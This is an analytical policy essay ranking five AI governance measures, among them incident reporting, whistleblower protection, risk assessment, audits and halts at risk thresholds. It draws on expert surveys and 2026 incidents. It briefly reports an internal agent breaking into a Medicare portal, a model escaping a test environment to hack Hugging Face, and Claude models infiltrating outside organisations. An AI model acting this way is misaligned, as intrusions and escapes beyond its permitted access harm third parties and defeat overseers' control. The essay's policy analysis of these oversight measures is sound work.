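The best evidence on what employees reveal comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US financial markets regulator. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. In about four-fifths of the cases where the employee was named, the employee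 reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important duties.

These figures support both legal protection and financial rewards, though they cover only frauds that somebody exposed. They also may not fully apply to AI. A false invoice is clearly wrong, but an engineer who thinks a safety test was too short may be unsure whether she has anything to report. The US government can also pay a whistleblower out of the money it recovers from a fraudulent hospital, whereas a near miss at an AI company may produce no money to share.

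Whistleblowers can only report what they know, and between June and August 2026 there may have been no one at OpenAI who knew about the Medicare breach. Some staff knew by 12 August at the latest, and one of them could have told the Australian government in the weeks before Sam Altman, the chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. Kwon later said that Altman had not known about the breach at the time of that meeting.

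A law like California's probably would not have protected her, because a low-impact intrusion is not a catastrophic danger and keeping quiet about it did not break the state's narrow reporting rule. A broader duty to report incidents would have made the silence a violation that she could safely disclose, so whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting work better together than either does alone.

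The main side effect of whistleblower protection is that companies may share sensitive information with fewer of their own staff. Some of this is good security, but if only five people see the results of a dangerous-capability test, fewer people can notice a mistake, and the company can more easily guess who reported it. Disclosures could also expose trade secrets or instructions for an attack, which is a reason to protect reports to a secure public body more strongly than posts on social media. Even so, a government can mandate whistleblower protection now with few drawbacks, as long as it doesn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

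### Risk assessment before release

The developer nearly always conducts the first assessment of a new model, because nobody else has the model yet. Respondents to the thresholds survey were strongly concerned that companies might downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44). A government can reduce this problem by requiring the company to consult outside specialists, record their disagreements and name the executive who made the final decision.

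A bigger weakness is that a duty to assess risks before release would not yet have applied to the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had not released it. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Other incidents in 2026 also happened during testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's Claude models infiltrated three outside organisations. A pre-release assessment can itself cause harm, because testers give the model difficult tasks to see what it can do.

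The 2024 surveys focused less on this danger. Uuk and colleagues defined the assessment as covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and dangerous capabilities, but in the Medicare case nobody misused the model. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for checking thresholds before deployment (1.46), less for checking during training (0.83) and lukewarm support for checking before training (0.46). Both surveys took place well before the incidents of 2026, and the same experts might answer differently now.

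A legislature could move the trigger from release to the first time a company connects a model to the internet or to tools that can affect other people's systems. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, too many to assess separately. A company could instead assess each type of test once and set conditions for every run of that type, such as which websites the model can reach, what sets off an alarm and who can stop the run. It would repeat the assessment when it used a much more capable model or loosened the conditions.

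OpenAI has asked California to require that frontier models be monitored during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI has already built such monitoring, so the rule would cost it less than it would cost competitors that have not, but that does not make the proposal bad. Australia is also considering a duty to maintain safety controls throughout development and deployment, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

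California already receives summaries of internal-use risks, which could prompt a regulator to ask about weak test environments. But the summaries are quarterly, so they can't stop an intrusion that takes an hour, and they cover only catastrophic risks.

There is little direct evidence that compulsory assessments make AI safer. The state planning laws that reduced factories' toxic releases suggest that making companies study their own risks can help, at least for a few years. The main side effect is slower research, which could include safety research that needs models to act freely in realistic settings. A government could reasonably mandate a short written assessment now and pilot the earlier trigger with a few developers before fixing its details. Leading companies already assess models before release, so most of the additional benefit would come from assessing models used internally and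 from covering developers that skip the assessment today.

### Risk thresholds that someone else sets

The measure that experts rated in 2024 would have a third party set clear limits on a model's risk or capabilities. If the model crossed one, its development or deployment would halt immediately. The thresholds survey, whose white paper is hosted by the University of Oxford, shows which parts of this idea experts agree on.

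Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, mostly from a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In September and October 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements, including some on four types of threshold. The table shows average agreement on the same scale from −2 to 2.

| Type of threshold | What defines it | Should it exist? | What should follow if a system crosses it? |
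|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, together with adequate safeguards | 1.13 | Add safeguards (1.23); pause if adequate ones are impossible (0.83) |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Examine the system further before release (1.49); apply a strict rule such as a ban on release (0.00) |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Pause development and deployment (1.27) |
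| Compute threshold | The amount of computation used in training | 0.28 | Assess the risks further (0.97) |

The statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute divided the experts most. Supporters say compute is easy to measure and verify. Critics say it is a crude proxy for risk, that developers can evade it, and that better training methods will make it outdated. Experts from the private sector gave an average rating of −0.17 to using compute to pick out systems for closer examination, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The published confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.148 to −0.43, which can't be right because the difference itself, −0.955, falls outside it. The first figure is probably a misprint for −1.48.

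The division is only a weak argument against existing laws, which mainly use compute to decide which developers have duties. Respondents as a whole moderately supported that kind of use (0.68), and they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

Experts supported pausing at a red line but had no collective view on a strict rule for risk thresholds. The difference makes sense because testers can at least try to observe a capability, while a risk threshold needs a probability that nobody can estimate reliably. According to the paper's executive summary, most participants wanted companies to disclose a breach and inform key stakeholders but did not agree on other measures. Yet pausing at a red line had a higher average than public disclosure (0.81).

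Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questionnaire may have implied that they were. Support for thresholds in general may therefore be somewhat overstated. The answers on who should set them are more informative. Respondents rejected leaving this to companies alone (−1.43) or to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that also included academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

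Even a panel that agreed on a red line would find it hard to tell when a model had crossed it. In 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The Medicare agent broke into a government server by itself but did little damage. A company facing a halt would argue that the line depends on the harm a model has done, in which case the agent had not crossed it. If the line instead depends on the harm a model could do, someone would have to estimate what would have happened on a more important server.

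Enforcing the halt is harder still. A government can check that a chatbot is no longer on sale, but it can't easily see whether the developer is still training the model or using it internally. An inspector at a data centre can see that the machines are running without knowing what they are computing. The developer could move the work abroad, or ask a court to suspend the order while competitors caught up. The developer would also need to know what evidence would let it resume.

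Halts work in some industries. In March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The commission had licensed every reactor and knew where each one was, and anyone could tell whether it was producing electricity. AI regulators do not yet have a comparable licensing system or an equally easy way to check whether a halt is being obeyed.

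The prospect of a halt can also make companies less willing to look for dangerous capabilities, which may be the measure's worst side effect. For now, a government should not make halts automatic. It can fund better tests and ways of verifying what data centres are doing. It can also pilot thresholds that trigger a notification and closer examination, which had broad support in the survey. And it could draft an emergency power before a crisis, with rules on appeals and restarting.

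### The five measures compared

The table applies the tests to a government with working courts, several frontier developers and a modest expert staff. Its entries and order are judgements based on the evidence, and no survey has asked experts to rank the measures this way.

| Measure | Is it technically ready? | Can a government require and check it? | What would a duty add? | Main side effect | Next step |
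|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident reporting | Yes, for incidents that companies detect | Yes, though missing reports are hard to spot | A lot, especially from companies that would keep quiet | Cost of searching for incidents, and too many reports | Mandate |
| 2. Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, through ordinary courts | A moderate amount, since company promises are weak | Companies share less with their own staff | Mandate |
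| 3. Risk assessment before release | Partly | It can check the document more easily than the judgement | Little at leading companies before release, more for internal use | Slower research | Mandate a short version and pilot an earlier trigger |
| 4. Third-party audits | Partly | Not yet on a large scale | Potentially a lot, if access is deep | Delayed releases and false assurance | Fund and pilot |
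| 5. External thresholds with a halt | No, for most risks | Barely | Potentially the most, since few companies now promise to stop | Companies avoid tests that could trigger a halt | Wait on halts, fund the science and pilot milder triggers |

Whistleblower protection costs less than incident reporting but ranks second because it depends on someone taking a personal risk, while a reporting duty applies every time. The order could easily be reversed, but both would still rank well ahead of an automatic halt unless someone found a way to verify that a company had stopped.

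The order changes with a government's circumstances.

| Order | Starting case | Little capacity | No domestic frontier developer | Catastrophe judged imminent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection | Incident reporting | Thresholds with a halt |
| 2 | Whistleblower protection | Incident reporting | Risk assessment | Audits |
| 3 | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Audits | Whistleblower protection |
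| 4 | Audits | Audits | Whistleblower protection | Incident reporting |
| 5 | Thresholds with a halt | Thresholds with a halt | Thresholds with a halt | Risk assessment |

A government with little capacity should start with whistleblower protection because existing courts can handle most of the enforcement. Incident reporting comes next, if someone will read the reports. An existing cybersecurity agency could do this, starting with a narrow list of incidents. For risk assessments, the government could ask developers for copies of documents they already prepare for California or the EU. It could also accept audits by bodies accredited by a larger country, although those auditors may not have examined the risks that matter most locally.

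Whistleblower protection matters less in a country where no frontier developer is based. An Australian law can't easily stop a company in San Francisco from dismissing an employee there, though Australia could still accept the employee's information. Incident reporting becomes even more valuable, because the evidence of harm in Australia may be held abroad. The government also has some leverage over foreign companies. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI and Anthropic are awaiting clearance for large data centres in Australia, where they have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power. Australia could make approval depend on prompt incident reports, and require risk assessments and audits of any company that sells to public bodies. It could stop work at a data centre in Australia but couldn't prevent the same work from being done elsewhere.

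If a government judged a catastrophe imminent, the expected loss would be so large that even a crude and costly halt could be worthwhile. The government might then use compute as a rough trigger, despite the experts' doubts, because stopping some harmless training would matter little in comparison. Audits would move up to second, with government specialists working inside the companies without waiting for an accreditation scheme. Whistleblowers would matter more than company reports, because a company that expects a halt has a strong reason to withhold evidence for one. A written assessment by the developer would add least in the time available.

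Urgency would not make a halt easier to enforce, however. This order makes sense only for a government with power over the developers or their data centres, and preferably with an agreement that binds competitors abroad. A mistaken halt could also let a less careful company take the lead. The emergency power should therefore expire after a short period, perhaps 60 days, unless the government can justify keeping it to the legislature or a court.
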